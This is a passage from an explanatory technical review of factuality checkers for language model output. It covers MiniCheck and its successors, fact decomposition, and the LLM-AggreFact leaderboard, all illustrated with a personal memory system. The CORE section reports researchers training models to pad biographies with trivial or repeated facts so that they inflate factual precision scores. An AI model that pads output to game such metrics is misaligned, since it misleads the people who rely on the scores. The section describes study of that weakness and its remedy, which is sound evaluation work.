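Some of the resulting labels are wrong. Three of the developers read 40 examples from each method without seeing the labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. The training labels matched their final verdicts for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. The readers' individual first verdicts matched the final ones 85% and 88% of the time, so the labels were somewhat worse than one person's judgement. Many of the disputed cases were borderline. In one, the claim said that a woman married in Spean Bridge, while the article said only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

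Both methods remove evidence so that a claim is no longer supported. Neither is designed to make a claim stronger than its source, as Priya's memory system did when it turned "might close" into "closes". The synthetic examples therefore give a model little direct training on that error.

### Training and verdicts

The two methods supplied 7,000 examples each. The developers added 21,000 more from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an entailment dataset whose human writers tried to fool a model. They kept only the examples that had fooled the model and relabelled both "contradicted" and "neutral" as "unsupported".

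MiniCheck trains three models. The largest and best, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and is based on Google's Flan-T5. The other two have about 355 million each. One is based on DeBERTa, and the other is AlignScore, trained further on only the 14,000 synthetic examples. Training for all three ended with the document-to-claim examples, because finishing with real articles gave better results than mixing all the examples together.

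MiniCheck uses the usual threshold of 0.5. Most scores are close to 0 or 1, so small changes to this threshold make little difference. If there are several documents, MiniCheck scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score:

score(claim) = max over documents D of M(D, claim)

where M is the trained model. The claim is therefore supported if any one document supports it. Long documents get the same treatment, since MiniCheck-FT5 cuts them into chunks of about 500 words and keeps the best chunk's score.

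This rule can fail in two ways when the documents are Priya's past conversations. If she says in March that her sister is named Meena and in April that Meena works at the Lyon office, neither conversation alone supports "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office", so MiniCheck will probably reject the claim. If Priya then says in May that Meena has moved to Paris, the April conversation still supports "Meena works at the Lyon office", and taking the highest score hides the newer information. A developer could avoid the first error by joining the conversations into one document, but would then run into the chunk limit.

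### Results in 2024

The developers tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims they compiled from ten earlier datasets. The table gives the average balanced accuracy and the cost of checking all 13,000 test claims at 2024 prices.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
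| AlignScore | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| SummaC (best sentence match) | 67.9 | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | $1.87 |

MiniCheck's accuracy came within a point of GPT-4's. Its cost of $0.24 covers renting one graphics processor for about 18 minutes, so a developer whose rented processor sits idle for most of the day would save less. The accuracy comparison also favours MiniCheck a little, because GPT-4 had to answer "yes" or "no" without seeing any worked examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) later found that adding nine examples to the prompt helped eleven of the twelve general models they tested.

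MiniCheck's score depends heavily on its synthetic data. When the developers trained the same Flan-T5 model on the 21,000 ANLI examples alone, it scored 59.9. Using all 163,000 ANLI examples raised the score to 61.4, while adding either half of the synthetic data raised it above 71. AlignScore also improved, from 70.4 to 72.7, after further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples, less than 0.3% of the number it had already been trained on.

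The elaborate procedure for generating training data also mattered. The developers tried two simpler methods, asking GPT-4 either to write a supporting article and then alter it, or to insert an error into a summary. Models trained on this data did not learn to combine information from several sentences, and one did worse than chance on test examples made with the claim-to-document method.

MiniCheck also did well on the biographies from the FActScore study. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used about 3,000 of the facts that people had labelled and found that MiniCheck-FT5 judged 83.1% of them correctly, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o. A version of FActScore's free method, which combines a LLaMA judge with a token check, scored 73.2%, and accepting every fact would have scored 57.4%. For a developer who wants verdicts on single facts, MiniCheck would have been clearly better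 than the free method.

The developers acknowledge several limits. MiniCheck doesn't explain its decisions, so a user who sees a rejected sentence has to work out which part is wrong. Splitting the sentence into facts can help locate the error, but it did not make MiniCheck more accurate overall. None of the test datasets required evidence from separate documents or from distant parts of one document. All the training examples were in English, and the developers found no suitable dataset for testing other languages.

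### Larger models and harder claims

The most direct successor applies the same training method to a larger model. According to Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the company started with InternLM 2.5, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters, and again used 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones. The name includes "Llama" only because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic examples, replacing GPT-4. Bespoke Labs credits much of the improvement to how it selected examples and sources, but it keeps those methods private, so others can't check how much they contributed. The model reads up to 32,000 tokens at once, so most single conversations would fit without being split, which removes the chunk problem described above.

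FactCG, a checker from Microsoft, changes the training claims. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how many links between people, places or things a reader must follow to verify a claim. "Meena works at the Lyon office" takes one link, and "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office" takes two. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71% of the supported claims needed only one link, compared with 43% to 51% in real answers and summaries by language models. MiniCheck had therefore trained on simpler claims than the ones it would have to check.

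To make harder examples, GPT-4o lists the links in a document, and a program picks a chain of three or four. GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain, then removes one link from the document to create an unsupported example. Lei and colleagues also turned multi-step questions from two public datasets into claims. In total, they added about 16,700 examples to MiniCheck's training data.

The altered document is labeled as not supporting the claim because supporting text was removed, so no language model has to judge it. Lei and colleagues consider this an advantage because GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge cannot enter the labels. But the remaining text may still support the claim. In MiniCheck's claim-to-document method, this happened often enough that the check removed more than half of the incomplete articles.

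The next table compares models trained with and without the added data, on a version of LLM-AggreFact with eleven datasets. "Tuned" means the researchers chose the best threshold for each dataset using labelled examples.

| Base model | MiniCheck, 0.5 | FactCG, 0.5 | MiniCheck, tuned | FactCG, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| DeBERTa | 73.1 | 75.6 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
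| Flan-T5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 76.7 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the harder examples helped only the DeBERTa model. FactCG's reported win over GPT-4o, which scored 75.9, also depends on tuning the threshold. Someone without labelled examples to tune on should expect the lower, fixed-threshold figures.

Lei and colleagues then tested whether the checkers combine sentences. They took Wikipedia claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and removed a necessary sentence from each source. A checker that combines sentences should accept the claim before the removal and reject it afterwards. Of the claims that MiniCheck-FT5 accepted at first, it rejected only 37% once the evidence was incomplete, even though its training was designed to teach this skill. The Flan-T5 version of FactCG rejected 46%, and the best model in the test rejected 54%. A checker like this could approve a memory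 entry that joins two facts which the conversation never connected.

Seo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 7-billion-parameter version, which did much worse than the best large model on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Adding synthetic examples of such claims to the training data narrowed the gap without harming results elsewhere.

### Checkers that explain their verdicts

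Other successors write out reasons, which MiniCheck could not do. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with the 52,000 examples used for FactCG. A large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote an explanation and a verdict for the examples in the first stage of training. The researchers kept an example only if its verdict was right, its explanation made a smaller model more confident in the right answer, and it helped that model with a varied set of other cases. This filtering and a second stage of training used about 28,000 examples.

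In the second stage, the 8-billion-parameter checker practised on new claims and received a reward for each correct verdict. It received another reward if an untrained model also reached the correct verdict after reading the checker's explanation. On a cleaned-up set of twelve tests, the checker scored about the same as GPT-5.2 at less than 1/100 of the cost. The choice of examples again mattered. Without the filtering, the checker's score fell from 86.4 to 81.2, close to the 80.7 of Bespoke Labs' model.

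The checker's explanations call for more caution than its verdicts. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of the explanations, but only for claims that the checker had judged correctly. The ratings therefore leave out wrong verdicts, the cases users most need to know about, since a fluent reason for accepting a bad memory entry could make the mistake harder to spot.

Smaller models can write reasons too. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter checker that uses the evidence to justify its verdicts, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter checker that writes a short rationale before it decides. Each of the 15,660 training examples in *InFi-Check* (2026) links the sentences of the claim to the source sentences that support them.

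### Using a checker on unfamiliar text

A small checker may also do badly on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic claims about finance. The model's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on test examples made by the same process, but only from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63% on two financial datasets built by other researchers. Part of the larger gain probably came from learning the style of the synthetic examples.

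The same model did little better than chance on scientific peer reviews. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that breaks a reviewer's comment into its underlying premises and checks them. Replacing the general language model in the checking step with MiniCheck lowered the system's score from 63.0 to 54.0, on a scale where 50 is chance. Some premises concern general knowledge rather than the paper under review, and MiniCheck can only compare a claim with a document. This explains only part of the drop, because the score rose only to 56.8 when the general model checked those premises instead. Memory entries also differ from the news and Wikipedia claims in MiniCheck's synthetic data, so a developer should test MiniCheck on a sample of human-labelled entries before relying on it.

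## When splitting a text into facts helps a judge and when it misleads

*MiniCheck* tested whether checkers become more accurate when a language model first splits each claim into facts. Most of the test claims were single sentences, which usually gave two to four facts. A checker accepted a claim only if it accepted every fact in it. The results give little support to the usual argument for splitting, stated in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), that correct content can hide a single error from a judge that reads the whole text at once.

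| Balanced accuracy | Whole claim | Split into facts | Whole claim, decontextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| SummaC (best sentence match) | 67.9 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 | 66.4 |

Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. It also multiplied the cost by two to four, depending on the dataset. Running GPT-4 on the whole test cost $212 with splitting and $107 without it.

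The rule for combining verdicts, which accepts a claim only if all its facts are accepted, may explain part of the loss. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of supported statements and rejects 70% of unsupported ones, whatever their length, and its mistakes are independent. When a supported claim is split into three facts, the checker accepts all three only 0.95³ = 86% of the time. It rejects a claim with one unsupported fact and two supported ones 1 − 0.30 × 0.95² = 73% of the time. Splitting therefore lowers accuracy by nine points on supported claims and raises it by three on unsupported ones. It helps only if the checker judges short facts considerably better than whole claims, and MiniCheck was already trained to consider several facts at once.

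The last column of the table shows the effect of decontextualisation. GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven datasets so that each could stand alone, changing between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. No checker improved on average. The sources were already about the right subject, so a checker could usually guess who "she" was. However, a search through months of Priya's conversations for "She works there" would turn up very little. The developers therefore still expect both decontextualisation and splitting to help with retrieval.

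### Weak checkers and long texts

Other researchers had reported clear gains from splitting. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain the disagreement by combining three ways of splitting with three checkers. They searched for evidence for each fact separately, and a program combined the facts' scores into one verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, and FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers about twice as long. "MiniCheck" here is the 7-billion-parameter version.

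| Dataset and checker | No splitting | VeriScore's method | WiCE's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and harms strong ones. Their results show the harm more clearly. Splitting with FActScore's method, which produces the most facts, lowered MiniCheck's score by nine points on WiCE and GPT-4o-mini's by seven on FELM, while no gain in the table exceeds 2.2 points.

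Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Splitting lowers the complexity from k₀ to k₁, but it adds a risk of bad splits and more chances to retrieve the wrong evidence:

accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(k₁) × (1 − E)

Here e is the error from one search, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and running many searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 12%. If a weak checker judges 70% of long texts and 85% of short ones correctly, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 74.8%. If a strong checker judges 90% of long texts and 93% of short ones correctly, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 85.5% to 81.8%.

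Hu and colleagues varied the length of the text but did not measure e or E. They joined sentences from Bing Chat answers into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of facts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine facts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six facts, then dropped back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of facts was never larger than the number of sentences. Most memory entries are one sentence long, so this result is a reason to leave them whole.

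The evidence shown with each fact also affects whether splitting helps. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 facts, and human annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each fact. Splitting clearly improved verdicts on the rumours only when the judge saw each fact next to its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every fact brought no improvement and often made the verdicts worse. The best results are an upper limit, since the judge also received the correct label for each fact. When a model supplied those labels instead, wrong but confident labels harmed the verdicts more than labels of "unverified" did.

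How finely to split a text depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that a checker based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model did not perform best on the finest facts, and trained a small model to choose how finely to split for a given checker. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the splitter left a multi-part statement whole and the checker accepted it on evidence for only some of its parts.

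### Facts that lose their subject

A splitter can produce a fact that is true of the wrong person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson may support the resulting fact.

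Adding every known detail would identify her, but a source that confirms the medal might not mention that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF, so a checker would reject the fact for lack of evidence about those details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts". A molecular fact must keep its original meaning when it stands alone, and of all the rewrites that do so, it should be the one that the most documents support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is a good compromise.

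In the method's first step, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the subject of the fact and judges, based on its training, whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. In the second step, it rewrites the fact to include that detail from the original text.

Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

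| Form of the fact | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims judged correctly | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 77.5% | 22.4% | 68.7% |
| Cautious rewrite | 81.3% | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Free rewrite | 84.3% | 33.6% | 76.2% |
| Molecular fact | 81.5% | 38.8% | 74.7% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped, though the checker (AlignScore) still got most of the unsupported claims wrong. The free rewrite scored highest overall, but it often added unnecessary details. In a separate experiment, it changed "The album was released in 2018" to say that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released that year. A source that gives the year but doesn't call the album a compilation supports the original sentence but not the rewritten one. Such additions caused wrong rejections for 9.6% of claims with the free rewrite and 1.7% with the cautious one. A biography with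 dozens of facts could easily contain several wrongly rejected claims.

These results are compatible with MiniCheck's. Rewriting helps when the sources cover several people with the same name, but can only do harm when the source is already about the right person. The two-step method would not transfer directly to personal memory, because it depends on what GPT-4 Turbo already knows about a name. If Priya has a sister and a colleague who are both called Meena, the model can only learn that from her conversations.

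### Splits that lose meaning

Some splits leave out information needed to understand a fact. Hu and colleagues use the example of a ChatGPT answer that said the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, "will depend on a variety of factors", including its performance in combat. FActScore's method produced the fact "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the factor affects. VeriScore's method, which keeps only claims that evidence could settle, left the sentence out.

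Splitting can just as easily lose conditions. Suppose Priya says "Meena will move to Paris if the Lyon office closes", and a memory entry repeats her words exactly. A bad split might turn the entry into "The Lyon office will close" and "Meena will move to Paris". The conversation supports neither claim, so a checker would reject the entry.

Hu and colleagues sorted such faults into four groups: missing context, ambiguity, too many fragments and altered meaning. They had GPT-4o look for these faults in each list of facts, explain them and rewrite the list to fix them. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method on FELM from 57.9 to 67.0. Checking the answers without splitting them had scored 65.3, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost. For VeriScore's method, this step added only about one point.

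Recent splitters make fewer outright mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 facts extracted by a language model. Only one of the facts misrepresented the original text, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, describes a similar review of 120 passages. Eleven had faulty splits, most often because the meaning had changed slightly, and correcting them barely changed the scores. Both teams were reviewing their own systems, but the results suggest that misstating the original text is now a small part of the problem.

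### Scores raised by trivial and repeated facts

A factual precision score can mislead even when every split and verdict is correct. Adding "Priya has a sister", "Meena is a person" and "Meena has a job" to Priya's memory store raises its factual precision from 67% to 83% (five entries out of six), although these entries contain no new information and the unsupported entry about the office closure is still there.

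In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies consisting of obvious statements, and trained another copy to repeat easy facts in different words. They did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
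| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

CORE, their remedy, is a filter between the splitter and the checker. It first estimates how surprising each fact is, given a list of trivial statements such as "this person exists":

weight of a fact = −log P(fact | trivial statements)

With natural logarithms, a fact with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. CORE then selects the facts that give the largest total weight without any selected fact entailing another. It also limits how many selected facts don't follow from the sentence they came from. The checker receives only the selected facts.

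For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so CORE can keep only one. It keeps the longer fact, which is less predictable. The three additions to Priya's store all follow from existing entries, so CORE should remove them and return the precision to 67%.

The filter makes scoring stricter in one respect. If the long sentence about Collins had the wrong year, the text would get no credit for correctly calling him a pilot. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their scores with human ones, so the experiment shows that CORE resists padding but not that it measures precision more accurately. CORE also depends on the entailment models that compare the facts.

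### True facts in a false order

A judge that checks facts separately can also miss an error in how they fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example with three people. In the true story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the false version, she goes out with John first, and this appears to provoke the violence. Each event happened, so a judge that checks them one by one will accept them all.

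The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with four false versions. To make a false version, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in a summary, and a program shuffled them by a set amount. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as if it happened next. Human readers checked 200 of these stories and found that almost all preserved the events but changed the meaning.

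The table shows how well several methods told true summaries from false ones. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a method gives a true summary a higher score than a false one, so guessing gets 50%.

| Method | Average | Least shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

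FActScore did no better than guessing. A better judge wouldn't help, because the source supports each fact on its own. The same model did 14 points better when it read the whole text, though it still missed many false stories.

DoveScore, the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose, separates events from lasting descriptions. It checks all of them against the source, then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

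DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of all the facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text has four events and two descriptions, all supported. The four events form six pairs. If two neighbouring events are swapped, one pair is wrong, and the score is 4/6 × 5/6 + 2/6 = 89%. If all four events are in reverse order, the score is 33%. Swapping two neighbouring events can reverse cause and effect but lowers the score by only 11 points, which may be one reason why DoveScore does badly on the least shuffled stories.

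On average, DoveScore is only one point ahead of the whole-text judge, but it can also show which facts failed. The only relation it checks between events is their order, so it would miss a false "because" between two events in the right sequence.

### Which of the two texts to split

Everything so far concerns splitting the text under test. When a judge compares an answer with a reference answer, it could split the reference instead. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four designs, each of which handles the whole task in one call to a model:

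- **Split the answer:** list the facts in the answer and check each one against the reference.
- **Split the reference:** list the facts in the reference and check whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both:** make both lists and do both checks.
- **Split neither:** judge the whole answer by a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

The judge labels each answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference should count as partially supported.

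Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and built two answers to each question, for 400 rows per dataset. One answer was an exact copy of the reference, labelled supported. For TruthfulQA, whose questions are ones people often get wrong, the other answer was usually a common misconception, labelled unsupported. ASQA has questions with several possible readings, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. For these two, the second answer contained only the first half of the expected answers, labelled partially supported.

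| Accuracy (%) | Split the answer | Split the reference | Split both | Split neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 86.8 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
| **QAMPARI** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
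| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.8 | 93.0 |

On ASQA, splitting the reference into facts worked far better than splitting the answer for every judge. The difference came from the incomplete answers, since every design accepted nearly all the exact copies. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers as partial when it split the answer, and 87% when it split the reference.

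Splitting an answer into facts doesn't show a judge what the answer leaves out. For example, one ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference says that it began on 28 July 1923, but that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The incomplete answer gives only the first date. A list of the answer's facts has one item, which the reference supports, so Claude Opus 4.6 called the answer supported. A list of the reference's facts has two items, one of which is missing from the answer, so the same model called the answer partially supported when the reference was split instead.

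Zhang considered whether wording could explain the difference, because the main prompt for splitting the answer did not mention completeness and the rubric did. On a sample of 50 ASQA rows, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with a splitting prompt that asked for completeness and 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric. Allowing longer output did not close the gap either.

On TruthfulQA, which tests for contradictions instead of omissions, splitting the answer did at least as well as the rubric for every judge. For example, one question asks which side of the road to drive on. The reference says that it depends on the country, and the wrong answer is "the right side". Claude Opus 4.6 correctly called this answer unsupported when it split it into claims, but partially supported when it used the rubric. Zhang suggests that checking each claim separately makes contradictions easier to notice. The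 advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested only on these two designs. For each of the other two judges, the advantage came from four questions.

On ASQA, splitting both texts was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, and it used 71% to 74% more tokens than the rubric. Splitting the reference alone used 28% to 29% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA, a modest increase for the gain in accuracy. On QAMPARI, it used 63% to 69% more tokens and barely improved accuracy, because the rubric was already nearly perfect.

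Zhang's labelling method favours splitting the reference. Zhang created the incomplete ASQA answers with a rule that removed half of the expected content, and a judge that splits the reference looks for that kind of gap. To check the effect, Zhang labelled 60 of the rows by hand, 20 from each dataset. The hand labels differed from the rule on nine rows, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported. One of these answers gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, as the question asked, but left out the amendment's earlier passage, which the reference also covered.

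| Correct verdicts out of 60 | Split the answer | Split neither | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels built by rule** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| **Labels by hand** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 53 | 52 |

When scored against the hand labels, the designs ranked in the opposite order for all three judges. Splitting the answer beat the rubric by only one or two rows, and one person assigned all the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so the sample is too weak to show which design people would generally agree with. It does show that the best design depends on whether "supported" means "nothing in the answer is wrong" or "the answer contains everything in the reference". For a memory system, the first meaning suits checking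 an entry against its conversation, and the second suits checking whether a store contains the expected facts.

Splitting the reference also looked much worse on answers that models wrote freely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled all 100 full answers as supported without checking that they covered the reference. Judges that split the reference accepted 19% to 36% of them, compared with 30% to 74% for the rubric. Some of the rejected answers were probably incomplete. But an ASQA reference often contains details that nobody asked for, and a judge that checks it fact by fact will penalise an answer for leaving them out. Anyone who uses this design should first remove from the reference anything that a good answer could omit.

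## How often the best checkers agree with people on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used for MiniCheck's 2024 results, now has a public leaderboard where developers compare their checkers. Each test item has a claim, one or more source documents and a yes-or-no label from expert annotators, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Adding an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, increased the test set from about 13,000 claims to 29,320.

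The table shows what each dataset contains. The last column gives the range of balanced accuracy among the six published systems with the highest averages in November 2026, as reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Claims | Supported | Six leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries based on given documents | 16,371 | 92% | 87.0–90.5 |
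| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 80% | 59.0–60.6 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 59% | 82.7–89.2 |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 23% | 88.6–91.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 1,566 | 24% | 77.0–80.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 73% | 71.4–78.6 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 81% | 79.7–83.7 |
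| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 76% | 72.4–75.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 90% | 63.9–67.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 51% | 75.5–78.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and the pages they cite | 358 | 31% | 82.7–87.1 |

A system's score is the plain average of its balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets. RAGTruth supplies more than half the claims but counts for only one eleventh of the score, so a few verdicts in a small dataset can noticeably change the result. For example, AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by 1/57 × 1/2 × 1/11, or about 0.08 percentage points.

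### The decision models at the top

| System | Maker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 |

Hobbs and Hinson copied these standings from the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and checked them again six days later. They have a commercial interest in the comparison because they founded the company that sells GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three models and, by their measurement, scores 79.51. They released its verdict on every claim and the scoring script, so anyone can recompute that score.

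GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, less than changing one AggreFact-CNN verdict would move the score. Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% confidence interval of 78.5 to 80.5 for their own score, which covers all five systems in the table, and they call the top two statistically indistinguishable. Progress has been slow. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck once led the leaderboard with 77.4, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*, and the current leaders score only about two points higher.

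All five systems in the table are decision models, which several companies released in 2026. A decision model reads text as a language model does, but it returns numbers instead of writing a reply. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three kinds of question that Jev can answer: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a rating on a scale. For a yes-or-no question, the user supplies a statement, and Jev returns its confidence in that statement as a number from 0 to 1. MiniCheck also returns a score, but it can only compare a claim with a source. A decision model can also do other tasks, such as sorting emails or ranking search results.

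Jev's format suits memory checking because Jev accepts one text with many questions and answers them in parallel. A developer could send Priya's conversation once and ask about every entry that came from it. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

The developer still has to choose a threshold. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) warns that many people keep the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. LLM-AggreFact tests all systems without tuning a threshold for each dataset, although tuning can reportedly raise scores slightly.

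### Equal scores from different mistakes

Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three models working alone on 2,992 test claims, 272 from each dataset. They don't disclose the models' names and call them Readers A, B and C. A and B are commercial decision models, and C is a frontier model, one of the most capable general language models.

| | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
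|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A (decision model) | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Reader B (decision model) | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| Reader C (frontier model) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

Readers A and C are one point apart in balanced accuracy, but A wrongly accepts about a third of the unsupported claims, while C accepts about a fifth. C also wrongly rejects twice as many supported claims as A. Which is better depends on whether a false entry in a memory store does more harm than a lost true one, which the leaderboard score doesn't measure.

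The score also doesn't measure how often a checker agrees with people. GauntletScore has higher balanced accuracy than Reader A, but the rates Hobbs and Hinson give for each dataset imply that Reader A agreed with the human label on about 86% of the 29,320 claims and GauntletScore on about 82%. A checker that accepted every claim would have agreed on 78%. Reader A agreed more often because most of the claims are supported and it accepts more of them.

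In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, university researchers Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave several models 2,675 complete responses from RAGTruth and asked whether each contained anything that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. Three models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%.

| | Clean responses accepted | Faulty responses caught |
|---|---|---|
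| Perplexity's Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% |
| Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol (general language model) | 71.2% | 94.1% |

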